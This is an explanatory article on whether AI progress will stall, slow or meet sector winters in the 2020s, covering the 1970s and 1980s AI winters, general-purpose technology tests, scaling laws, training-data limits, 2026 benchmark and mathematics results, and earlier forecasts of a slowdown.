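# Will AI progress stall in the 2020s? Continued growth, a general slowdown, or winters in single sectors

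## What a stall and an AI winter are, and what happened in the earlier winters

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that require thought when people do them, such as translating, writing programs, diagnosing illness or driving. Researchers founded the field in the 1950s. Funders pulled back twice after large promises, in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and researchers came to call such a retreat an "AI winter". AI has attracted more money and users in the 2020s than in any earlier decade, and people disagree about whether the growth will last to the end of the decade.

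Some people see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. They expect AI systems to keep gaining ability through 2029. Others expect progress to slow or stop across the whole field, and commentators have repeatedly forecast a new winter since 2018. Still others expect AI as a whole to advance while driverless cars, medical AI, robots or office software disappoint the people who paid for them.

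These forecasts are partly about different things. The ability of the best systems, their use and the investment in them can each stop growing while the others continue to grow. Ability can rise while use stays flat, for instance when a developer keeps its strongest model in-house. Deployment, or putting a system into ordinary use, can spread for years after ability has stopped rising, because offices and hospitals are slow to adopt what already exists. Investors can fund a technology on expectations alone, and they can stop funding one that still works. Much of their money goes to capital spending (spending on lasting assets, here mainly data centers and chips).

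A *stall* is a year or more in which the best AI systems gain little or no ability across most kinds of task. In a *slowdown*, gains continue but at a clearly lower rate than before. An *AI winter* is a period in which funding and interest fall sharply across AI as a whole, whether or not the systems' abilities suffer. A *sector winter* is a fall in funding, products and expectations for AI in one area of use while AI advances in others.

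AI progress can slow sharply without stalling. A common measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. If the doubling time lengthens to twelve months, yearly growth falls to twofold, which is a marked slowdown but nowhere near a stall. A flat horizon in programming alone would not be a stall either, if systems were still improving at most other work.

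As of December 2026, a stall "in the 2020s" would have to begin between 2027 and 2029. Because a stall must last a year to count, one that began in mid-2029 could not be recognized until 2030.

### How a current model is built and improved

Most frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are large language models. Each is built around a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text cut into small pieces, and the network gives every possible next piece a probability. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually follows. The error is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight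 contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes the result as another way of capturing knowledge, extensive and easy to access, but uncurated and very hard for people to inspect.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model produces many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and the training program makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in high-scoring attempts. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly and automatically, such as code that must pass tests. Developers rely on human ratings or another model's judgment for tasks like essays and business plans, and these are weaker signals.

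Developers can also use more computing power when a model runs, without changing its weights. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce several answers from which a checker picks the best. An agent is a model connected to software that carries out its commands, such as a search or a test run, and returns each result so that the model can issue the next command. This can continue for hours if needed, and several agents can divide a large job among them.

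These gains come from two general sources, scaling and algorithmic progress. Scaling means using more data and more compute (the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems). Algorithmic progress means finding methods that give the same performance with less compute, or that add new abilities. A shortage in one place, such as a lack of fresh text for the first stage, need not stop gains elsewhere. Progress would stall only if several of these routes weakened at about the same time or hit a shared bottleneck. AI had far fewer routes to improvement in the earlier booms, and the best-known systems of the 1980s improved mainly when people wrote more rules by hand.

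### The Lighthill report and the winter of the 1970s

Early AI researchers made bold promises. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to take over every human function in organizations in much less than 25 years. Funding came from a few sources, chiefly the American military, and could be withdrawn quickly. American support for machine translation dried up after a damning expert report in 1966, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM.

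The best-known setback happened in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, was receiving more and more applications for AI work, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing it to buy an American DEC-10 computer. The council's chairman asked an outsider, the Cambridge applied mathematician James Lighthill, to survey the field. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished in July 1972. The council published his survey early in 1973, together with replies from specialists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

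Lighthill's survey sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people for a specific purpose, such as reading printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Lighthill saw respectable progress in both, though often less than researchers had hoped. Category B, which included general-purpose robots, was supposed to be a "bridge" between the other two that made AI a single science. Lighthill found progress there "even more disappointing" and had trouble identifying good reasons for the work.

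The main technical criticism was combinatorial explosion. If a program plans by trying out sequences of actions and has ten options at each step, it faces a hundred sequences after two steps and a hundred billion billion after twenty. Methods that worked on toy problems would therefore fail on real ones. John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, answered in a *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the field had known about this problem from the beginning. He also noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI and named many authors but no specific papers.

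The survey was also somewhat less independent than it looked. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), drawing on Agar's reinterpretation of the affair in *What is science for?* (2020), says that the council gave Lighthill strong guidance on what it expected. Haigh goes further and writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh.

Accounts differ on how much damage followed. Bundy (2019), who had come to Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, gave a talk on *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* and blamed it for a drastic cut in AI funding in Britain and across the world. In Britain the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. The next major push grew out of a research council meeting in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey programme, a computing effort of about £350 million. The report's worldwide effect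 is much less certain. Haigh points to a separate cause in the United States, where Congress, worried about military influence on universities, barred the Pentagon's research agency (ARPA, from then on DARPA) in 1973 from funding work without a direct military purpose.

Haigh's stronger evidence is the membership of the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists. It grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, the years that popular accounts treat as the depth of the winter. Membership is cheap and measures interest, so the figures cannot show that grants held up, but they make it hard to believe that the field was shrinking. Bundy and Haigh can both be largely right, because the cuts fell on a few prominent laboratories, where most of the people who later wrote the memoirs had worked.

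Research also continued. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built Mycin, a program that diagnosed blood infections, and turned its reasoning part into a reusable tool. IBM began the statistical work on speech that later displaced hand-written grammar. Neural networks, the ancestors of today's models, were the one approach that did freeze, and this began before the Lighthill report. A 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown how little a network with a single layer of weights could do, and by the 1980s the leading AI textbooks left the subject out or dismissed it in a line or two. Britain's experience in the 1970s fits the definition of an AI winter within one country, but worldwide the evidence points to a change of sponsors and of favored methods.

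### The expert-system boom and the warning of 1984

Feigenbaum's line of work, expert systems, became the next boom. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviews the expert, writes candidate rules and runs them on test cases. When the program makes a mistake, the engineer traces the chain of rules that led to it and goes back to the expert. The rules are separate from the inference engine, which applies them, so in principle a company could buy a "shell" with no rules in it and fill it with knowledge of its own trade.

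The showpiece was XCON, also called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It began with 480 rules for turning customers' orders into workable configurations of parts. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to another of Haigh's columns, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM. Other accounts give $40 million over six years. Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation computer project, and DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which had a self-driving military vehicle as a test case. Senator reports that estimates of investment in expert systems for 1985 alone run to about $1 billion.

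At the American AI conference of 1984, a panel discussed whether things would end badly for the field. Drew McDermott of Yale described an "AI Winter" as a worst case in which the military vehicles would fail, Japan would give up, every startup would go under, and researchers would rename their projects to escape the stigma. "I don't think this scenario is very likely to happen", he said. Popular histories instead credit Roger Schank and John McDermott with warning there of a chain reaction like a nuclear winter, in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. The transcript, published as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), contains no such chain reaction.

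Schank, also of Yale, called the press irrelevant and feared big business. He said large firms were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. He expected those groups to fall short and company presidents to complain to the top of the Defense Department, which paid for much of the research. He worried just as much that researchers were leaving science for startups of their own accord. John McDermott doubted the whole premise. He thought customers who got something useful, even if it was less than they had dreamed of, would become better informed and keep paying. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among companies but steady government money, and saw no chance that the agency would repeat its 1970s cuts to speech research.

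### The bust, and the research that continued through it

Ohlander predicted correctly what would happen to the companies, but he was wrong about his own agency, DARPA. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned the autonomous vehicle and moved its computing money toward high-performance numerical machines. Haigh attributes the retreat to disappointing projects and budget cuts, and his account shows no sign of the complaints from company presidents that Schank had predicted.

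Businesses found expert systems hard to maintain. The systems could not learn, so people had to revise the rules whenever products or practices changed, and the answers were unreliable in cases the rules did not cover. By 1989 DEC was employing 59 technical staff to maintain its systems, an expense few other firms could afford. Senator adds that the systems often automated only a small part of a professional's work, a problem that had little to do with their technical quality. Even a program that diagnosed well saved doctors little time, since diagnosis is a small part of their job.

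The market for Lisp machines, commonly estimated at about half a billion dollars, began to collapse in 1987. These were expensive workstations, made by firms such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., with hardware designed to run Lisp, the programming language of most AI research. Much cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo, which sold to far more customers, overtook them. The collapse is weak evidence of stagnation in AI, because researchers could do the same work on the cheaper machines.

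The wider retreat was nevertheless real and long. According to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell to a low around 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By the definition above, this was an AI winter, at least in the United States and Britain. In South Korea, AI funding and publications kept rising through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

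AI continued to progress during the winter that followed the expert-system boom, so it was not a stall. In 1984 IBM's speech system could transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe needed a night for each sentence. By the end of the 1990s ordinary home computers could take dictation of continuous speech. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation in 1986, at the peak of the boom, and ten years later commercial machines were using neural networks from Bell Labs to read the digits on bank checks. Judea Pearl's 1988 book gave AI a workable way to reason with probabilities. Database makers built expert-system rules into their products, and companies went on using them as "business logic".

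Much of this work went by other names. IBM did not regard its speech group as doing AI, and the neural-network researchers called their work machine learning or pattern recognition. Counts based on the label "AI" therefore exaggerate how far research declined, although they are a fairly good measure of how much the label helped a grant application.

Haigh gives three reasons why early AI depended so heavily on its sponsors: a handful of laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had produced almost nothing that other customers would buy. The first two are true again today, on a far larger scale, but the third is not. Senator cites figures of more than $252 billion in corporate AI investment in 2024, about eighty times the 1985 estimate after adjusting for inflation, and of 78% of organizations using AI for at least one function. If funders withdrew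 their money now, funding would fall from a much higher level, but AI companies would have many customers already using their products, which the AI laboratories of 1973 did not.

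## The case that AI lasts as a general technology and keeps improving

People who expect AI to last usually begin with those customers. Fenollosa (2025), in *The end of the winters*, argues that earlier booms left researchers with mostly useless models once the big promises had failed, whereas today's models already do valuable work and could keep doing it for decades even if they never improved. Fenollosa, who blogs about science and computing, thinks AI companies are overvalued and expects at worst an "AI autumn", in which researchers with less money build smaller models that do the same work. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, reaches a similar view from helping mid-sized companies use AI. Stringham compares AI's valuation to that of the internet in 1996, when parts of it were wildly overvalued and others undervalued.

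A bolder claim is that AI's abilities will keep growing. The first finding of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on the field, is "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating." This claim needs different evidence from the claim that AI will last. If a bank in 2029 still sorts documents with a model from 2026, AI has lasted, but that doesn't show whether newer models can do more.

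The claim that AI will last is much easier to defend than the claim that it will keep improving. Anyone can download the weights of many capable models and run them on their own machines, so these models would remain available even if the companies that made them went bankrupt. But they probably wouldn't stay useful for decades without retraining. They would lack information about new laws, products and software, and expert systems showed that keeping a program current can be expensive. A search tool can supply new facts, but somebody would still have to pay for some retraining.

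### Three tests of a general-purpose technology

In the 1990s the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed three tests for a general-purpose technology. It should be widely used, keep improving and so keep lowering its users' costs, and lead to further inventions. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, applied these tests to electricity and information technology in the United States. They point out that most technologies have all three characteristics to some degree, so whether one qualifies depends on how strongly it has them.

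Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely by survey. Stanford HAI puts adoption among organizations at 88%, and the consultancy McKinsey's 2026 survey also found nearly nine in ten. But *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organizations with revenue above $1 billion. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of all employers, most of them small, and asks only about the previous two weeks. Its figure rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the tables in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in November 2025 about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work, while only about 18% of firms said they used AI.

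AI use is also spread across sectors, though unevenly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports early May rates of 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. Larger firms use AI more, so the overall rate is higher when firms are weighted by number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that around the turn of the year the rate was 18% of firms, or 32% with that weighting.

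Short dips in these surveys deserve some suspicion. In September 2025, a widely shared chart appeared to show large firms retreating from AI. Willison (2026) redid the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found use among firms with at least 250 employees at 40.7%, up from around 30% in February. The Census Bureau had broadened its question in November 2025, from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, so the results before and after that change are not comparable. In October 2026 it changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. The two surveys since then gave 24.2% and 25.0%.

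AI therefore passes the first test on breadth, but most of this use is shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a forty-hour week. Agents are even less common, with deployment below 10% in nearly all business functions, according to Stanford HAI.

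On the second test, users are getting more for their money. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes how R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, re-created abilities that had previously needed more compute. Stanford HAI estimates that the median value American users get from generative AI tripled between 2025 and 2026, and many of those users pay nothing.

The evidence on further inventions is thinner. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports that AI-related publications in the natural, physical and life sciences each grew by 26% to 28% in a year, but this is better evidence of interest among scientists than of discovery. A better example, also from Lynch, is the first weather system to use AI at every step from raw observations to finished forecasts.

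### What happened with electricity

Thomas Edison's company opened a large power station in New York in 1882. At the end of that decade, electric motors supplied well under 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached roughly 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it didn't pass 50% until the 1920s.

Part of the delay came from how factories first used electric motors. Many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and they left the building and work routines unchanged. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then remove the shafts, rearrange the floor and change how materials moved through it. Manufacturing productivity surged between 1919 and 1929, about four decades after the first power stations.

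AI's effects on business look similar so far. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The same executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. Stringham complains about companies that hand out chat licenses as if access alone would change how they run. This is much like fitting an electric motor to a factory's old drive shafts.

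The comparison with electricity makes the weak results of 2026 less alarming, but it cannot show that large gains are coming. A technology that never produced them would look the same at this stage. The comparison also cannot show when any gains would arrive. AI reaches people over the existing internet, and Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years. Electricity needed new wires, and nearly 70% of American households had it by 1929, 35 years after the electric era began by Jovanovic and Rousseau's dating. But reorganizing a hospital or an insurer may take as long as reorganizing a factory did, however quickly the software arrives.

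Electricity also shows that a technology can stay in use without improving quickly. Its adoption by American factories leveled off around 1930, and it has remained their main source of power ever since. Its price relative to consumer prices fell by a factor of about 10 over the twentieth century, or roughly 2% a year. The relative price of computers fell by a factor of 10,000 in about forty years, or roughly 21% a year. Jovanovic and Rousseau caution that the price of a kilowatt-hour misses improvements in motors and other equipment, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error. They found that electricity was more widely adopted than computers, although computers improved faster.

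AI could follow electricity in this respect and still pass the economists' second test. Suppose developers halved the price of 2026's abilities every year until 2029 and added no new ones. Users' costs would keep falling, more firms would find AI worth buying, and AI would be a general-purpose technology even though its abilities had stalled.

### How new sources of gains have followed old ones

Supporters of the case for continued growth need evidence beyond wide use, and they usually cite the past few years, when developers found new ways to improve models as older ones became less effective.

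RAND dates the first period from 2012 to 2023, when scaling meant training ever-larger models on more data. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. This method has diminishing returns. A model's average error in predicting text is roughly proportional to *C* raised to the power −κ, where *C* is training compute and κ is a small number. If κ is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase.

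*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) observes that progress has continued despite these diminishing returns, but argues that developers can sustain it only by repeatedly doubling the useful compute they get from their resources. To cut the error by 11% every year in the example above, they would have to increase effective compute tenfold each year. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power behind AI models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of three.

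The next change came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. Both companies used reinforcement learning to train their models to write out their reasoning, and both models did better when given more compute at the time of use. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think, which spends extra compute on each problem, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

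AI companies then began running agents in teams. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which one agent running Claude Opus 4 divided a question among several others running Claude Sonnet 4. By September 2026 OpenAI was using about 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematics problem.

Supporters can also point to methods of improving AI that developers have barely used. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists four ways AI might advance from human level to far beyond it: further scaling, a new kind of architecture, AI that improves AI, and coordination among many agents.

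### The evidence of 2026

Stanford HAI's finding that AI abilities are not leveling off is well supported up to the spring of 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, the best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year. On OSWorld, where agents carry out ordinary computer tasks, success rose from 12% to about 66%. Lynch adds that agents' success on Terminal-Bench, another test of practical computer work, rose from 20% to 77.3%. Gains across several kinds of task are hard to reconcile with a stall.

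The claim that progress is "accelerating" has weaker support. One year's rise cannot show that progress is faster than it was the year before, and a test can measure little further progress once models score nearly 100%. AI also still performs poorly at some tasks. The best model read analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, and robots succeeded at 12% of household tasks.

Results from the autumn of 2026 extend the record by more than half a year. On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). Credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing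 of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s (both described in Scott Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

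No AI system in 2024 could have done any of this. The proofs also strengthen the case that AI meets the third test, since they are themselves discoveries. But they are limited evidence of general ability, because a formal proof is the ideal verifiable task.

### Whether another source will arrive in time

The newer sources of gains have limits of their own. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the results of reinforcement learning with an S-shaped curve:

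pass rate = *R* + (*A* − *R*) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R* is the share of tasks the model passes before this training, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the compute spent, *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and *B* is 1. It reaches 40% when *C* equals *M*. Tripling the compute takes it to 50%, and tripling it again takes it only to 56%. The ceiling depends on the training method and the set of tasks, so a better method can raise it, but more compute alone cannot.

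Accuracy gains from letting AI work for longer at the time of use can level off too. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), researchers let agents run for longer and longer, telling them to continue whenever they tried to stop. Accuracy levelled off. The growing record of earlier steps interfered with the agents' reasoning, and they got questions wrong that they had answered correctly on shorter runs. Splitting a job among several agents avoids some of this, but it requires a way to pick out the right answer. The proof checker Lean does that in mathematics, but most work has no equivalent.

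"Substitution" is also a slightly misleading name, because the newer methods add to the older ones instead of replacing them. Reinforcement learning works on a model already trained on large amounts of text, and a team of agents is usually many copies of one or two models. This helps to explain why progress has been so fast, but it also makes the methods less independent than they seem when listed separately. All of them need compute, so a shortage of chips or power would weaken them all at once.

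The record contains only three changes, and two of them arrived in the same model. A simple rule for estimating the chance of another success after *n* successes in *n* attempts is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which gives 80% for three successes and 75% for two. The rule assumes that each attempt is equally hard, which is doubtful here, but even so it leaves a substantial chance of failure.

A new method could also arrive too late to prevent a stall. Eighteen months passed between GPT-4 and o1. Other models improved in the meantime, so progress did not stall, but a gap that long without such improvements would be a stall. The expert-system bust is a more worrying precedent, since backpropagation had already been published when the market collapsed and still took years to reach commercial machines. It is reasonable to expect another year of gains in 2027, because current methods were still producing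 major results in November 2026. The record is a much weaker guide to 2029, when developers may depend on a method that nobody has yet shown to work.

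## The case that progress will slow or stop

People who expect a slowdown argue that further gains from existing methods will cost more and more, and they doubt that another method will arrive in time. They also point to limits on chips and electricity. Their technical argument starts with a 2020 result that AI companies took as good news.

### Diminishing returns

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a language model's prediction error falls as developers add weights, text or compute. The error followed a power law, and some trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Developers could therefore estimate the benefit of a larger model before paying for it. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, published GPT-3 a few months later.

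The same curve looks much worse to anyone paying for the next model. With the exponent of 0.05 from the earlier example, halving the error requires

(*C*₂/*C*₁)^−0.05 = 1/2, so *C*₂/*C*₁ = 2^20, or about a million.

If compute grew fourfold every year, a millionfold increase would take ten years. Without better chips or methods, the successor to a $100 million training run would then cost about $100 trillion, close to a year of the world's economic output. If this reduced the average error from 2 to 1 (in natural logarithms), the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next piece of text would rise from 14% to 37%. Adding only weights or only text would not solve the problem, since each doubling of either lowers the error by just a few percent, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

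These figures are now history, and the picture that replaced them is in one way less favorable. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that includes a floor:

error = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of pieces of text. The constant 1.69 is the error from the part of human writing that nobody could predict. For Chinchilla, DeepMind's model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the formula gives an error of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. More weights and text could remove only about an eighth of that error, however much compute was used.

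The usual reply is that a model's usefulness depends on its abilities, which can improve even when its prediction error barely falls. Most of a text is easy to predict, and many abilities show up only in the few hard parts. A model that learns to multiply can complete "17 × 24 =" correctly, but its average error over a page barely changes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Akshit Sinha and colleagues, 2025) argues that small improvements also add up over long tasks. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. Cutting the rate to 0.5% doubles that length to 138 steps.

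The power law also describes only the first stage of training, but many of the gains since 2024 came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

This reply defeats the argument that ability must improve more slowly because prediction error falls more slowly, but it doesn't show that ability will keep rising. Theory offers little help, because researchers still do not know why the error follows a power law (*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025)). A power law predicts that gains will continue but cost more and more, so on its own it supports a slowdown much better than a stall. Progress from scaling would stop only if developers could not or would not pay for the next increase, or if they ran out of something money cannot easily buy.

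### The supply of text

A shortage of good text may slow progress. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann's team later found that the number of weights and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, so a hundred times the compute calls for about ten times the text. This finding made the supply of text a much more pressing problem.

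Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised the estimate. They put the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032. The estimate changed because filtered web pages had turned out to be better training material than they had assumed, and because developers could use the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, though the benefit of repetition faded after that.

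A rough calculation gives a similar date. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion pieces of text in 2024, a twentieth of the estimated stock. By Hoffmann's rule, training on twenty times as much text requires 400 times the compute. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, developers would use the entire stock in 2028, a little over four years later.

Developers have responded by having models write training text, though an early worry was that this would ruin the models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that when they trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, rare material disappeared and the later models produced nonsense. By the ninth round, one passage about medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that this "model collapse"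 depends on discarding the human text. When they kept it and added the synthetic text, the error stayed within bounds.

Synthetic text has worked well in several forms. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot used a model to reword training material for Kimi K2. In its test, a model trained once on each of ten rewordings answered 29% of factual questions correctly, compared with 24% for one trained ten times on the original. Microsoft's small model phi-4, trained in 2024 on about 40% synthetic data, beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, even though GPT-4o had written much of its training material. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned from 100 million machine-made examples without any human proofs, and solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems.

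Rewording existing text adds no new facts, but it helps a model learn the ones already there. In geometry and programming, a computer can check new examples, so compute is the main limit on the supply of good ones. Nobody has an equally easy way to produce new, reliable text about how a negotiation went or why a patient stopped taking a drug. The data shortage is therefore a weak argument for a general stall before 2030, but a fairly good one for uneven progress, with AI performance on verifiable tasks moving further ahead of its performance on the rest.

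### Memory, interpolation and learning on the job

Some critics think that more data of any kind would not enable language models to solve truly new problems. François Chollet, a software engineer who designed a well-known test of reasoning, has described the models as interpolating between things they have memorized. On this view, a model does well on problems that resemble its training data and fails on those that don't, so more training only widens the range of problems that resemble the data.

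Good evidence for this came in 2024, when Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems and models' accuracy fell by up to 65%. In a problem about counting kiwis, they added that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

Chollet's test, ARC, consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of colored grids. GPT-3 scored 0% on it in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more compute. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and began work on harder puzzles.

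The mathematical results of 2026 are even harder to explain as memorization, since there was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to memorize. A defender of the interpolation view can answer that the proof recombines known techniques. That may be true, but much human research does the same, and a limit that permits such results can't by itself cause a stall. The interpolation objection is stronger in areas where a model can't test thousands of attempts against a checker.

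The lack of continual learning is a better-founded complaint. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so the model can use what a person tells it during a task but retains nothing once that text is gone. Updating the weights after every task is difficult because neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Researchers have known about this "catastrophic forgetting" since the 1980s.

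Human workers become valuable largely by picking up the habits of one workplace over months, and a model with fixed weights can't do this in the same way. In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared working with such models to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, sending them away at the first mistake, and writing better instructions for the next student. Developers partly make up for this with longer inputs, files of notes that an agent reads before it starts, and frequent new versions of the model, but a page of notes holds much less than a person learns in a year of practice.

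However, models made rapid gains from 2020 to 2026 despite being unable to learn on the job. This limitation could slow progress only if most of the remaining tasks require such learning. That is more plausible for office work than for mathematics, and it would limit AI's usefulness in office work before progress levelled off everywhere.

### The AI100 report of November 2026

The most prominent recent statement that scaling is reaching its limits comes from AI100, a Stanford-run study in which an expert panel assesses the field every five years. Its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared on November 10, 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of twelve, which included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker.

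The AI100 panel concludes that scaling produced the main advances in generative AI over the past five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints" (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). According to Constantin (2026, *Stanford AI100 report*), the panel argues that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects further progress to come mainly from better algorithms, smaller models, and letting models reason for longer.

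Both reasons concern supply and price. Neither implies that extra compute has stopped improving models, and the panel expects methods to change rather than progress to end. Constantin's headline, that scaling is "running out of road", is stronger than the panel's wording. The panel also warns that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

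Its forecast also has a gap, because the expected successor to scaling, letting a model reason for longer, is still limited by compute, one of the two constraints. Longer reasoning uses a great deal of compute when the model runs rather than when it is trained. Smaller models and better algorithms would help, but only if they improve quickly enough to make up for slower growth in compute.

The panel warns readers that events will already have overtaken its findings, and Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten days after the report appeared. The panel's predecessors had been too cautious. Announcing a talk by Wooldridge, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) asks why the field's insiders in 2021 underestimated how far scaling would go.

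### Predictions of a slowdown since 2018

Sceptics have made similar arguments for eight years, long enough to check how they turned out. In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a researcher in computer vision and robotics, published a blog post called *AI winter is well on its way*. OpenAI had just calculated that the compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, and Piekniewski saw no comparable growth in results. His main example was driverless cars. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona two months earlier. He thought a winter was almost certain, but did not say when it would come.

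He was right about self-driving cars for several years, and Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, but he was wrong about AI as a whole. OpenAI released GPT-2 nine months after his post and GPT-3 the year after that, and much of their improvement came from the growth in compute that he had treated as a bad sign.

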